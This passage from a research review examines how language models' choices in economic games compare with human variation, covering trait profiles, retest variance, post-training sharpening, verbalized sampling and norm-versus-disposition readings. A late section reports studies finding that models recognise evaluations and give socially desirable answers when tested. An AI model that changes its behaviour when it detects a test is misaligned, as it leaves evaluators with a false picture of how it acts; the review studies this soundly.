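More traits also made the predictions slightly worse, perhaps because a detailed profile is more likely to fit the other games by accident. The best three traits for prediction were altruism, trust and fairness, and only trust was also among the three that best matched the distributions. The finding that three traits are enough to reproduce the spread of choices therefore doesn't extend to predicting what a particular person will do.

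A randomly chosen person's choice is also a fairly easy benchmark to beat. If people's choices were spread evenly over the range, always guessing the median would cut the error by a quarter, from 1.43 to about 1.07, which is slightly better than the profiles' best result. But guessing the median requires data from that game, while profiles can be used to predict choices in a game that nobody has played yet.

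### Why a good fit doesn't show motives

Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't show that the model captures people's motives or reasoning. A person whose choices match "Altruism: 1 out of 5" may have kept the money for reasons unrelated to altruism. It is also unclear what changes inside the model when the number in the prompt goes up.

Their results support this warning. Risk aversion improved the match with people even in the dictator game, where the dictator faces no risk. The researchers also tested traits that should have nothing to do with the games, such as a preference for the colour orange and the amount of milk a person takes in coffee. Adding just one of these still substantially improved the match with individual people, because changing its level varied the model's choices and gave the researchers more to pick from. Adding more irrelevant traits soon stopped helping,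 and the economic traits did better overall, so the trait names do have some meaning.

The traits had broadly similar effects in four newer models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Strategic sophistication was the main exception, since its effects often differed between models in every game but the beauty contest. A mixture that relies on this trait might need new weights, or even different traits, for another model.

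### The same model, narrow and varied

The main results for both the digital twins and the trait profiles come from the same April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, so differences in model ability can't explain why the twins' answers were too narrow while the profile mixtures matched people closely. The twins answered survey questions and the profiles played games, but the larger difference is in how the researchers used the human answers.

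Peng and colleagues gave the model facts about each person and had it infer how that person would answer. Jackson and colleagues instead selected and weighted profiles to make the model's choices match the ones people had made. Their result shows that GPT-4.1 can make nearly the whole range of human choices in these games, but not that it can estimate how common each choice is, because that information came from the human data.

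If everyone on MobLab had kept the whole $100 in the dictator game, the researchers could have matched that too, by putting all the weight on a profile that keeps everything. The weights that fit MobLab's players would also be wrong for the non-students in Oxford, far fewer of whom kept everything. Without data on a group, a researcher wouldn't know which weights to use for it.

### Public goods games under new rules

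Fixing the profiles before looking at the results they have to match is a fairer test of prediction. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with repeated public goods games. They built profiles from 366 games and tested them on 250 others, with different players and 40 new sets of rules. The rules differed in group size, number of rounds, return on contributions, and whether players could talk to, reward or punish each other.

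A language model read the records of 3,691 players and scored them from 0 to 10 on up to 30 features. It gave a score only where the player's actions or messages provided direct evidence. The researchers then gave these profiles to simulated players and tested which features brought the results of 48 of the earlier games closest to those of real groups. The most useful feature was how sharply a player cut contributions after others behaved badly, for example by free-riding.

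For the new games, each simulated player received the profile of a past player drawn from games with the same options for talking, rewarding and punishing. The researchers didn't adjust the profiles to fit the new results. They compared groups on efficiency, which is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything, leaving aside rewards and punishments. They scored how close the simulated distributions were to the human ones. A score of 0 means the simulation did no better than a benchmark based on random contributions, and 100 means it came about as close as another sample of people would.

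| What the simulated players received | Score |
|---|---|
| The most useful feature only | 65.5 |
| Every feature with evidence | 62.5 |
| Descriptions of people in Twin-2K-500 | 18.6 |
| No profile | −1.0 |
| Backstories based on a US election survey | −8.7 |
| The most useful feature from the money request game | −68.0 |

A profile with one well-chosen feature closed about two thirds of the gap between the random benchmark and a new human sample, and it clearly did better than no profile despite wide margins of error. Descriptions from the dataset behind Peng and colleagues' twins helped much less. But those descriptions came from a different population, and the useful profiles came from people who had played public goods games, so the comparison can't cleanly show which facts about people matter. The score also measures how well whole groups did, so it doesn't show whether the models'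 individual contributions varied as much as people's do.

Alsobay and colleagues first posted the human results from their experiments after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Profiles based on earlier behaviour can therefore help a model predict the spread of results under rules it hasn't seen. But the model still needed thousands of earlier players' records, and different features ranked highest when the researchers switched to other models.

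Profiles had mixed effects when used to simulate a different type of game from the one they were based on. Those built from public goods games or bargaining games improved simulations of the money request game, but those based on the money request game made the public goods simulations much worse than using no profile. Even within a family of money request games, simulations could match the overall spread of requests well but still predict choices badly. When Na and colleagues pooled games with the same type of bonus, the best profile raised the score from 12.2 to 73.5. But when they compared each simulated request with people's choices under exactly the same rules, the model did better without a profile.

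## One model asked many times, many people asked once

Most comparisons set one model's repeated answers against single answers from many people. For this reason, Mei and colleagues called the mere fact that the two distributions differ "not informative". They suggested that one person asked repeatedly might vary about as much as a chatbot does. Na and colleagues instead gave each simulated player a different past player's profile.

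Other researchers have asked the same people to make such choices again, so it is possible to check this suggestion roughly.

### Splitting the human spread in two

The variance of a group's choices has two parts:

total variance = between-person variance + within-person variance.

Between-person variance is the variance of people's average choices. Within-person variance is the variance of each person's choices around their own average, averaged over everyone. Suppose Ana gives $0 as dictator one week and $20 the next, while Ben gives $40 and then $60. Their averages are $10 and $50, each $20 from the overall average of $30, so the between-person variance is 20² = 400. Every gift is $10 from that person's own average, so the within-person variance is 10² = 100. The variance of all four gifts is the sum of the two, 500.

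The MobLab dictators' gifts had a standard deviation of $21.7, a variance of about 471. If differences between people accounted for 60% of this variance, the other 40% (about 188) would come from variation within each person, and a typical person's repeated gifts would have a standard deviation of √188, or about $13.7. GPT-3.5's gifts had a standard deviation of $13.5. On this assumption, it varied about as much as one person does, and looked narrow only because the researchers compared it with many different people. GPT-4's standard deviation was 0, so the same argument doesn't explain its narrowness.

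### What happens when people choose again

The 60% is only an illustration, but retests can replace it. If each choice is a person's own average plus a chance fluctuation, and the fluctuations on different days are unrelated, the correlation *r* between people's first and second choices equals the between-person share of the variance. The standard deviation of one person's repeated choices is then

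total standard deviation × √(1 − *r*).

In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed workers on Mechanical Turk for four years. Their main measure combines six choices about dividing points with a stranger into one score of how much a person cares about others' payoffs. The first wave included 1,009 people. Their scores correlated at 0.79 with their scores a week later, among those who returned, and at 0.58 with their scores after four years, among those still taking part. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues (2022) measured 495 people monthly for six months and found that differences between people accounted for about 78% of the variance.

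Frei and colleagues found that choices in a single 100-point dictator game or prisoner's dilemma were substantially less stable than the six-choice score, probably in part because chance fluctuations partly cancel out over six choices. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites retest correlations for economic games of 0.57 to 0.63 over six weeks and 0.36 over 124 days.

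The lowest figure comes from Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in repeated economic games*. In ten sessions over three weeks, 154 people rated how much they wanted to play each of 16 trust games. Differences between people accounted for only 11% of the variance, after adjusting for the stakes and the partner's reliability. That may be too low, because the paper's formula uses π² for the within-person part, where the usual formula for this kind of model uses π²/3. If the 11% was calculated with the formula as printed, the usual one would give about 27%.

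Applying each figure to the MobLab dictators gives the following estimates:

| Measure and interval | Between-person share | One person's repeated gifts (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-choice score, one week | 0.79 | $9.9 |
| Six-choice score, monthly for six months | 0.78 | $10.2 |
| Economic games, six weeks | 0.57–0.63 | $13.2–$14.2 |
| Six-choice score, four years | 0.58 | $14.1 |
| Economic games, 124 days | 0.36 | $17.4 |
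| Trust games, three weeks | 0.11 | $20.5 |

GPT-3.5's $13.5 is well inside this range and almost exactly matches the six-week figures for economic games. But it comes from about 30 choices, so it could easily be off by a couple of dollars. It also depends on the temperature setting, which the researchers could have changed.

The human figures are also an imperfect benchmark. People change over four years, while a fixed version of a chatbot doesn't, so the shorter intervals are the better comparison. But people may then remember their earlier choices and repeat them, which a chatbot in a new session can't do. An exact human equivalent would require erasing a person's memory of the game before asking again, which isn't possible.

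Solving the formula for the retest correlation extends the comparison to other games. The next table uses the standard deviations from the 2023 comparison to show how high that correlation would have to be for one person's repeated choices to vary as little as the chatbot's did.

| Role | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Ultimatum responder | 0.48 | not calculated |
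| Trust investor | 0.88 | ≈0.96 |
| Trust banker | 0.52 | ≈0.91 |
| Public goods | ≈0.93 | ≈0.99 |
| Bomb risk | 0.56 | 0.50 |

In five of seven roles, GPT-3.5 varied about as much as one ordinary person might. GPT-4 did so only in the bomb risk game. In the other five roles with an estimate, it was steadier than even the most stable human measure above. The same calculation gives about 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V3, which Wang and colleagues tested in 2025. Mei and colleagues' objection therefore explains most of the narrowness of GPT-3.5 but little of the narrowness of the larger models that followed.

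A person could also have a standard deviation of 0 in one game. The within-person figure is an average, and some people would give half, or nothing, every time. Frei and colleagues found that people were fairly consistent about whether they took another person's payoff into account, but much less consistent about how much weight they gave it. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk sorted people into three types by their social preferences and found that people stayed in the same type over time. GPT-4's choices could be those of a very consistent person of one type, but a person that consistent across all five roles would be unusual.

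### One model, many users

Whether a chatbot varies like one person matters when describing the chatbot, but much less when it makes choices for a great many people.

If a thousand MobLab players each let the same chatbot choose their gift and gave it the same instructions, the between-person variance would disappear, because one system would make every choice. Even a chatbot whose choices varied exactly as much as one person's repeated choices would cut the standard deviation of the thousand gifts from $21.7 to about $13.7. GPT-4 would cut it to 0. That reduction doesn't depend on which human comparison is right.

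Real users send different instructions, describing their own circumstances and preferences, which restores some of the variance between people. GPT-4.1's choices covered nearly the whole human range when Jackson and colleagues varied the trait levels in the prompt, so a chatbot can respond to such differences. Variety is likely to fall most when users say little about themselves and accept the first answer.

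### Different models as a population

People also use different chatbots, so differences between models could replace some of the lost differences between people. In the dictator game, they hardly did so in 2024. The five flagship models that Xie and colleagues tested gave average gifts of $47 to $54, with a standard deviation of about $2. The standard deviation of people's own averages is about $17 if 60% of the human variance lies between people. The eight models that Li and Shirado compared, four of which reasoned before answering, varied more, with a standard deviation of about $8. Cooperation in repeated games varied far more, from 1.5% to 71.5% across models in Affonso's tests. How similar the models are therefore depends heavily on the game.

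Chatbots often write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as brainstorming ideas. A single model tended to repeat itself, and different models produced strikingly similar replies. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore add less variety than a user would expect.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar answers were in a setting closer to the economic games. The researchers asked people and 16 language models to name something, such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. Players in one group only had to give a valid answer. Players in a second group earned a reward for matching another player, and those in a third earned one for differing from another player. The researchers measured the agreement rate, the probability that two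 independent players give the same answer.

| Reward for | People | Two copies of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 31% | 72% |
| Differing | 3.5% | 27% |

When neither models nor people were rewarded, each of the 16 models agreed with a copy of itself substantially more often than two people agreed with each other. Pairs of different models also agreed more often than pairs of people, but the differences were smaller.

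The result for differing is more telling, because variety was the goal. A player who picks one of 26 letters at random will match another player 3.8% of the time, whatever the other player does. The models often correctly wrote in their reasoning that an obscure answer was best, but two copies that follow the same reasoning to the same obscure answer still match. Telling a model whether it was playing with an identical copy or a person made little difference on average. Having it write a long list of answers and then pick one at random did help.

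The agreement rate is also a meaningful measure for gifts in the dictator game. In Mei and colleagues' data, two randomly drawn people tied about 21% of the time, usually because they had given the same amount, while two GPT-4 sessions would agree every time.

### Why the answers bunch

Temperature is the simplest possible cause. At temperature *T*, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours options that were already likely.

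But most of the comparisons used each model's default temperature, often 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Ballestero and colleagues also found that raising the temperature lowered agreement but didn't close the gap with people, even at extreme settings. The probabilities must therefore be lopsided before the temperature setting is applied.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this to the people who rate replies during post-training. Psychologists have long found that people prefer what is familiar and easy to process. If raters prefer typical text for this reason, a chatbot trained on their ratings learns to produce more of it.

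The argument takes three steps. First, Zhang and colleagues write the score that a reply *y* receives as

score(*y*) = quality(*y*) + α × ln *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the base model gives the reply, and α measures the raters' taste for typical text. Next, post-training searches for a model that scores highly without moving too far from the base model. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. The solution to that problem is

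new probability ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(*y*)/β).

When several replies are equally good, as different gifts in a dictator game might be, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Any α above 0 makes the power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

For example, suppose a base model has learned the human distribution from the earlier dictator example. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7.

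| Gift | Base model | Power of 2 | Power of 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| $25 | 20% | 10.5% | 0.2% |
| $50 | 50% | 65.8% | 96.6% |
| Average gift | $30 | $36 | $48 |
| Standard deviation | $22 | $21 | $9 |

The value of β is illustrative, so the last column shows the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size in any real chatbot. Turning up the temperature does little to counter the sharpening. A temperature of 1.4 would lower the share of $50 gifts only from 96.6% to about 91%. Undoing the sharpening completely would take a temperature of 6.7, at which a chatbot writing whole sentences would produce gibberish.

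Sharpening also raised the average gift from $30 to $48, although no rater in this example favoured generosity. It can therefore make a model look both less varied and more prosocial if an even split is already the model's most likely answer. Sharpening the MobLab distribution, which almost certainly peaks at $0, would instead have produced a dictator who keeps everything.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α = 0.57 from real ratings of 6,874 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, and raters had judged them equally correct. The reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. A reply that was clearly more probable than the other was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one that was clearly less probable. With a second base model, α was 0.65.

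This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that their taste is the main cause of bunching. The researchers also measured how much replies differed in meaning at each stage of training for Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after training on preferences between replies. Part of the fall came earlier, when the model was learning from example answers. Raters' preferences between replies play no direct role at that stage, so their taste for typical text can't be the whole explanation. None of these tests used choices in economic games.

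Automated graders may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each example and found that automated graders matched them less well where people's tastes differed. A chatbot trained on such a grader's scores gets a poor signal about minority tastes. *PRISM* (2026) describes how training by trial and error stalls once a model's attempts become nearly identical, because the feedback then comes from variants of the same solution. This makes lost variety hard to regain.

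### Asking for a distribution

If sharpening pushes a model towards its single most likely reply, a researcher can ask for a reply that contains variety. Zhang and colleagues compare three kinds of request, which in the dictator game might look like this:

| Request | Most likely reply | Gifts drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you give? | $50 | Always $50 |
| List three possible gifts. | $0, $25, $50 | Each a third of the time |
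| List possible gifts with their probabilities. | $0 (0.3), $25 (0.2), $50 (0.5) | In the stated proportions |

Even a model that gives the same reply every time can produce varied gifts under the third request, because the software draws the gifts from the probabilities in the reply. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. Repeated choices show how much one model's answers vary, while a stated distribution estimates how common each answer is, so it is easier to compare with a group of people. The estimate can still be wrong, as it often was for Saxena and colleagues' decision models.

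The change can be large in simple tasks. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude Sonnet 4 said California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it named 20 states and said California five times. Models asked directly to roll a die gave very uneven results, and having them reason first made the results even more uneven. Asking for a list removed most of the unevenness, and asking for probabilities as well reduced it further.

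Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did no better than telling a model to list every answer, and sometimes did worse. On a set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain list prompt and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

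Coverage measures only which answers appear, not whether they appear in the right proportions. The stated probabilities did help with proportions. Zhang and colleagues compared them with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, and the probabilities matched those frequencies much more closely than lists or repeated direct answers did. They are therefore a decent guide to what people write about, which may differ from what people would choose.

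The test closest to the economic games used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a small payment to Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues had nine models play the person being persuaded, with descriptions matched to real participants, and compared the final donations with those from 200 human conversations. With verbalized sampling, the model wrote several possible replies at each turn, and the software picked one. The researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative curves of human and simulated donations, where a gap of 0 means the curves are identical.

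| Method | Gap in the distribution | Average error per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replies | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| List of replies | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Verbalized sampling, weighted by stated probability | 0.246 | 0.628 |
| Verbalized sampling, picked at random | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Small Llama model trained on human replies | 0.119 | 0.608 |

Verbalized sampling roughly halved the gap, and DeepSeek-R1 came as close to people as the specially trained model did. But for all nine models, picking replies at random worked better than following the stated probabilities. The two versions also differed in how many replies the model wrote, which may explain some of the difference, but the result gives little reason to think the models' probabilities were accurate.

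The models' overall mix of donations came to look more human, but their error in predicting what people would give in individual conversations hardly changed. The digital twins have the same weakness.

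## A model's values or the average of its training text

Sharpening can turn a model's most likely answer into its only answer, but it doesn't explain why the most likely gift was half the money. There are four plausible explanations. The model may reproduce how people behave, as far as its training text records it. It may reproduce what people write about how one should behave, which is more flattering than how they do behave. Post-training may have given the assistant a stable disposition to share and cooperate. Or the model may answer generously because it can recognise the test or has nothing to lose in it.

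These readings differ in what they predict:

| Reading | Average gift, of $100 | Spread | Across games | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: an average of what people do | About $26 | None if the model returns the average, about $22 if it samples | Follows human averages in every game | Small, because training texts overlap |
| Norm: an average of what people say one should do | About $50 | Narrow where people agree on the right answer | Follows each game's norm, so no single motive has to fit | Small where the norm is clear |
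| Disposition: a trait of the trained assistant | Whatever post-training favours | Narrow | One motive fits all the games | Large between developers with different training |
| Test: a reaction to being examined | Higher than in a disguised or costly version | Narrow if one answer looks best | Depends on how familiar the game is | Depends on how well each model recognises tests |

The readings can overlap. If post-training rewards an answer that people often describe as right, a norm from the training text could become a disposition of the model. One reading can still be wrong when the others are not, because each rules out something that the others allow.

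### Twenty-six dollars or fifty

Only the behaviour reading predicts an exact amount that researchers can look up. A model that returned the average of MobLab's dictators would give $26 every time. A model that sampled from their choices would also average $26, but its gifts would vary as much as theirs. A model that returned the most common human choice would almost certainly give $0, judging by GPT-4's scores in the behavioural Turing test.

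GPT-4 gave $50 in every session, which fits none of these. About 20.6% of people gave that amount, so the probability that 30 random draws from the human data would all be $50 is 0.206³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

Even if GPT-4 didn't learn from MobLab's records, it may have read about published experiments, in which people gave about 28% on average and giving nothing was again the most common choice. GPT-4 could be reproducing the average behaviour described in its training text only if that text mostly describes unusually generous people, such as the residents of the Missouri town who gave 47%.

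Other models come closer to the human average. GPT-3.5's average of $35 was only $9 above it, although its gifts varied less than people's. DeepSeek-R1's average of 28% almost exactly matches the published human average. But R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's two group dilemmas, so its match with human behaviour doesn't extend to those games.

### What models predict that people will do

A model might give half because its estimate of what people give is wrong. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, tested this by collecting the instructions for 108 dictator game experiments from 12 countries. They gave GPT-4 each set of instructions, told it to imagine 1,000 people in the experiment's country, and asked how many would make each choice.

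In one reply about a dictator with ten $1 bills, GPT-4 estimated that 200 people would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would leave half, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave everything. These estimates imply an average gift of about $3.75 if we take the middle of each range.

Most of the experiments used the standard rules, and 41 of these reported the full distribution of gifts:

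| | People | GPT-4's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing (41 experiments) | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half (41 experiments) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything (41 experiments) | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Average gift (94 experiments) | 30.6% | 42.4% |

GPT-4 overestimated people's generosity, but it still estimated that only about one person in six would split the money evenly. As dictator, it chose an even split every time. Its choices therefore didn't reproduce its estimate of what other people would do, unless the version that made the estimates differed a great deal from the one that played.

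The errors were larger in six all-or-nothing games that differed only in the verb describing the choice. When the instructions used "boost", 5% of people chose the altruistic option, while GPT-4 estimated 36.8%. With "steal", the figures were 29% and 55%. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most altruism, but it did not predict the unusually low figure for "boost".

Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism could come from the training text or from post-training on human ratings. The text is a plausible source because people make a similar mistake. In *Humans expect generosity* (Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez, 2017), participants rarely predicted that a dictator would give nothing, although many dictators do. A model could have picked up this belief without being trained to be kind. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’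 ability* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), which uses 106 of these sets of instructions, found that GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4o, both overestimated altruism and underestimated self-interest.

The gap between describing variety and producing it also appears outside dictator games. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the gap to instruction tuning and finds the failure in the probabilities the model calculates before the software draws a word. A narrow set of choices is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks information about how people differ.

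### Between the average and the ideal

If the choice doesn't come from the model's picture of what people do, it may come from a picture of what they ought to do. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* that a model's spontaneous answers are partly descriptive, reflecting what is common, and partly prescriptive, reflecting what is ideal.

Their method asks a model three questions in separate sessions. For television, the questions are how many hours a day the average person watches, how many hours would be ideal, and what number first comes to mind. The spontaneous answer's shift towards the ideal is then

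shift = (average − answer) / (average − ideal).

A shift of 0 means that the model gave the average, and a shift of 1 means that it gave the ideal. An early version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), reports one set of GPT-4 answers in which the average was 3.5 hours, the ideal was 2 and the spontaneous answer was 2.5. The spontaneous answer was 1 hour below the average and the ideal was 1.5 hours below it, so the shift was two thirds.

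In that version, GPT-4's spontaneous answers fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 everyday quantities. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the answers seem to reflect a habit of naming small numbers. The average spontaneous answer was between 2 and 5 for 28 of the 36 quantities, including 3.7 for the number of calories in a day and 3.2 for the hours of sleep in a night. The calorie answer counts as a shift towards the ideal only because the ideal (2,000) was below the average (2,400).

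A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 imaginary people, who averaged about 45. Each figure came with a grade. In one version, more hours earned better grades and doctors recommended the hobby. In the other, fewer hours earned better grades. When the researchers asked for the average, GPT-4 answered close to the truth in both versions. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers moved towards the better grades, according to the researchers' summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025). The hours were the same in both versions, so the approval must have caused the shift.

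The 2025 work extends the three questions to 500 concepts and 15 models. It reports that the pull towards the ideal grows with model size and post-training, and that a model's ideals often differ from people's. The summary does not explain where the ideals come from.

Applying the idea to the dictator game requires knowing which gift people consider ideal. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked a representative British sample to rate the appropriateness of every whole-pound split of £10. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion. They rated the even split most appropriate. With $26 as the average gift and $50 as the ideal, GPT-3.5's shift is about 0.4 and GPT-4's is 1. DeepSeek-R1's is only about 0.1, so the shift doesn't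 simply grow as models improve.

A formula that Niszczota and Antoniou take from earlier work shows how a norm could produce both generosity and a narrow spread. For a dictator who gives up to $50, it becomes

utility = money kept − γ × (50 − gift)²,

where γ measures how much the player minds falling short of the norm. The best gift is 50 − 1/(2γ). It is $0 when γ is 0.01, $25 when γ is 0.02, and $49 when γ is 0.5. People whose γ varies at the low end would spread out over most of the range from $0 to $50. Players with a γ above 0.5 would all give between $49 and $50, however much they differed from one another.

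The norm reading also fits GPT-4's odd answers as a responder in the ultimatum game. Niszczota and Antoniou note that past research found no clear norm for that role, and that is where GPT-4's answers split into two groups, at $1 and $50. But under the formula, a player has no reason to give more than half, since a larger gift costs money without bringing the player closer to the norm. The formula therefore doesn't explain why Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash frequently gave away most of the money in Einwiller and colleagues' tests.

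### What a disposition would have to do

The claim that a model values generosity can't be tested if it only restates choices researchers have already collected. To be testable, it has to set requirements that the model could fail: the model must have a tendency that favours a specified kind of outcome, persists when the wording and setting change, responds sensibly to costs, and predicts choices in new games.

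Xie and colleagues tested one of them, consistency across settings, by measuring how much the utility formula's error curves differed between games. A higher score means less consistency:

| Player | Ordinary formula | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| People, pooled | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.118 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.125 | 0.125 |
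| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.143 | 0.133 |

A single model with one stable motive should be more consistent than a group of different people, but only Mistral's model was more consistent on both versions. The measure is imperfect because the curves depend partly on the game itself. An offer of half fits a selfish player in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, so even a player who always splits evenly scores above zero. The same problem affects the human score, though, and three of the five models were still less consistent than the humans on both versions.

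Mei and colleagues also found that both ChatGPT models invested more in the trust game after playing the banker earlier in the same session, particularly when the banker had received a large investment. People learn from changing roles too, so this doesn't rule out a disposition, but it means a model has no single level of trust.

Differences between models give mixed support to the disposition reading. Affonso's models varied very widely in how much they cooperated. Different post-training could explain that range, but overlapping training text can't easily do so. In the dictator game, however, the five flagship models of 2024 all gave about half, as the norm reading predicts for a game with an obvious right answer.

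### Before and after post-training

If post-training creates the disposition, base models should lack it. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two-player matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, they gave the model the game's rules and history and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then measured how well these probabilities correlated with people's choices.

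The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same prompt format, it still won about five times as many comparisons as it lost, so formatting doesn't explain the advantage. In one-round games, however, the post-trained model won about four times as many as it lost. It also did better in the first round of the repeated games, before there was any history.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes a model towards normative answers. But "normative" can mean either rational in game theory or fair in most people's eyes, and these can differ. In the study's one-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

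The study also doesn't show whether base models are less generous than chatbots. It measures the correlation between a model's probabilities and people's decisions, which doesn't depend on the average level of either. Adding 20 percentage points to a model's probability of cooperation at every decision would not change its correlation with people's choices.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for a common cause inside one chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it pairs of dictator game prompts that differed in one word, which described the player as either generous or selfish. The model gave away an average of 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one and 46.4% with neither word. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to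 find the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts.

To test whether these features affected the gift, they kept the generous prompt but set some of the features to their values under the selfish prompt. Doing this to 328 features that are more active in multistep reasoning tasks cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing it to 328 randomly chosen unclassified features cut the gift by 0.6 points.

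Next, they combined the differences into a single adjustment and applied it to games they hadn't used to find it. Pushing the model toward generosity raised its average investment in the trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and pushing it the other way lowered the investment to 2.8%. Ultimatum offers and public goods contributions also moved in the expected directions. Answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment wasn't just making every number larger.

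This is the best evidence for the disposition reading, because unrelated answers memorised for each game wouldn't move together. But it fits fairness better than kindness, because the generous adjustment also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as an ultimatum responder. A player who cared only about the other person would have no reason to demand more.

The experiment also found the features by having the model play two characters. Any model that can portray both a generous and a selfish person needs some internal way of distinguishing them. These features can change how much the model gives, but that doesn't show why the unprompted assistant gives nearly half.

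### A reaction to the test

People's gifts aren't a pure measure of altruism either. *The effect of conversation on altruism* points out that dictators may also respond to cues about what the experimenter hopes to see. A chatbot could have learned the same habit of giving the answer that looks good.

In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many questions a model saw at once. The models described themselves more favourably when they saw more questions, which make it easier to recognise a personality test. GPT-4's scores moved by about 1.2 human standard deviations.

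Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a newer study, published in November 2026. Researchers gave 70 people and seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, questionnaires and open questions in German, and questioned each model ten times. The models' answers portrayed a more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable personality than the people's answers did. The models' profiles were fairly stable across sessions.

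The study doesn't establish whether the self-descriptions reflect a disposition, which would explain their stability, or socially desirable answering, which would explain why they are flattering. Its findings also differ from the 2023 results, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored below the median person on agreeableness. The models, languages and human groups differed, but the change is large enough to make self-description an unreliable guide to a model's values or biases.

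Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart much better than chance, but not as well as people did. A dictator game that states its rules and names a sum of $100 is probably easier to recognise as a test than most of the tests in that study.

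But a model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma might either cooperate, because cooperation looks good, or defect, because textbooks describe defection as the rational choice. In Kundu and colleagues' one-round version, eight newer chatbots defected essentially every time. If their answers were mainly a way to look good, they should have cooperated, since they had nothing real to lose.

The idea that the model treats the game as a test therefore fits GPT-3.5 better, since its gifts rose when the prompt mentioned a game host or asked for an explanation. GPT-4's gift didn't change with either wording. It may not have been responding to an audience, or $50 may already have been the answer an audience would approve of.

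### Whether to call it a value

The argument for calling GPT-4's even split a value rests on the way economists infer people's preferences from their choices alone. GPT-4 chose the same split in every session and under several wordings, which is more consistent than most people are. It would be odd to require more evidence for a model's values than for those of a person who behaves the same way.

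It also doesn't matter much that the habit came from text, since people too learn to share from what others say and from being corrected. A norm that a model absorbed from its training could be a value in every useful sense if it now guides the model's choices. The same tendency may therefore be both a value and an average of the training text, because "value" describes what it does and "average" describes where it came from.

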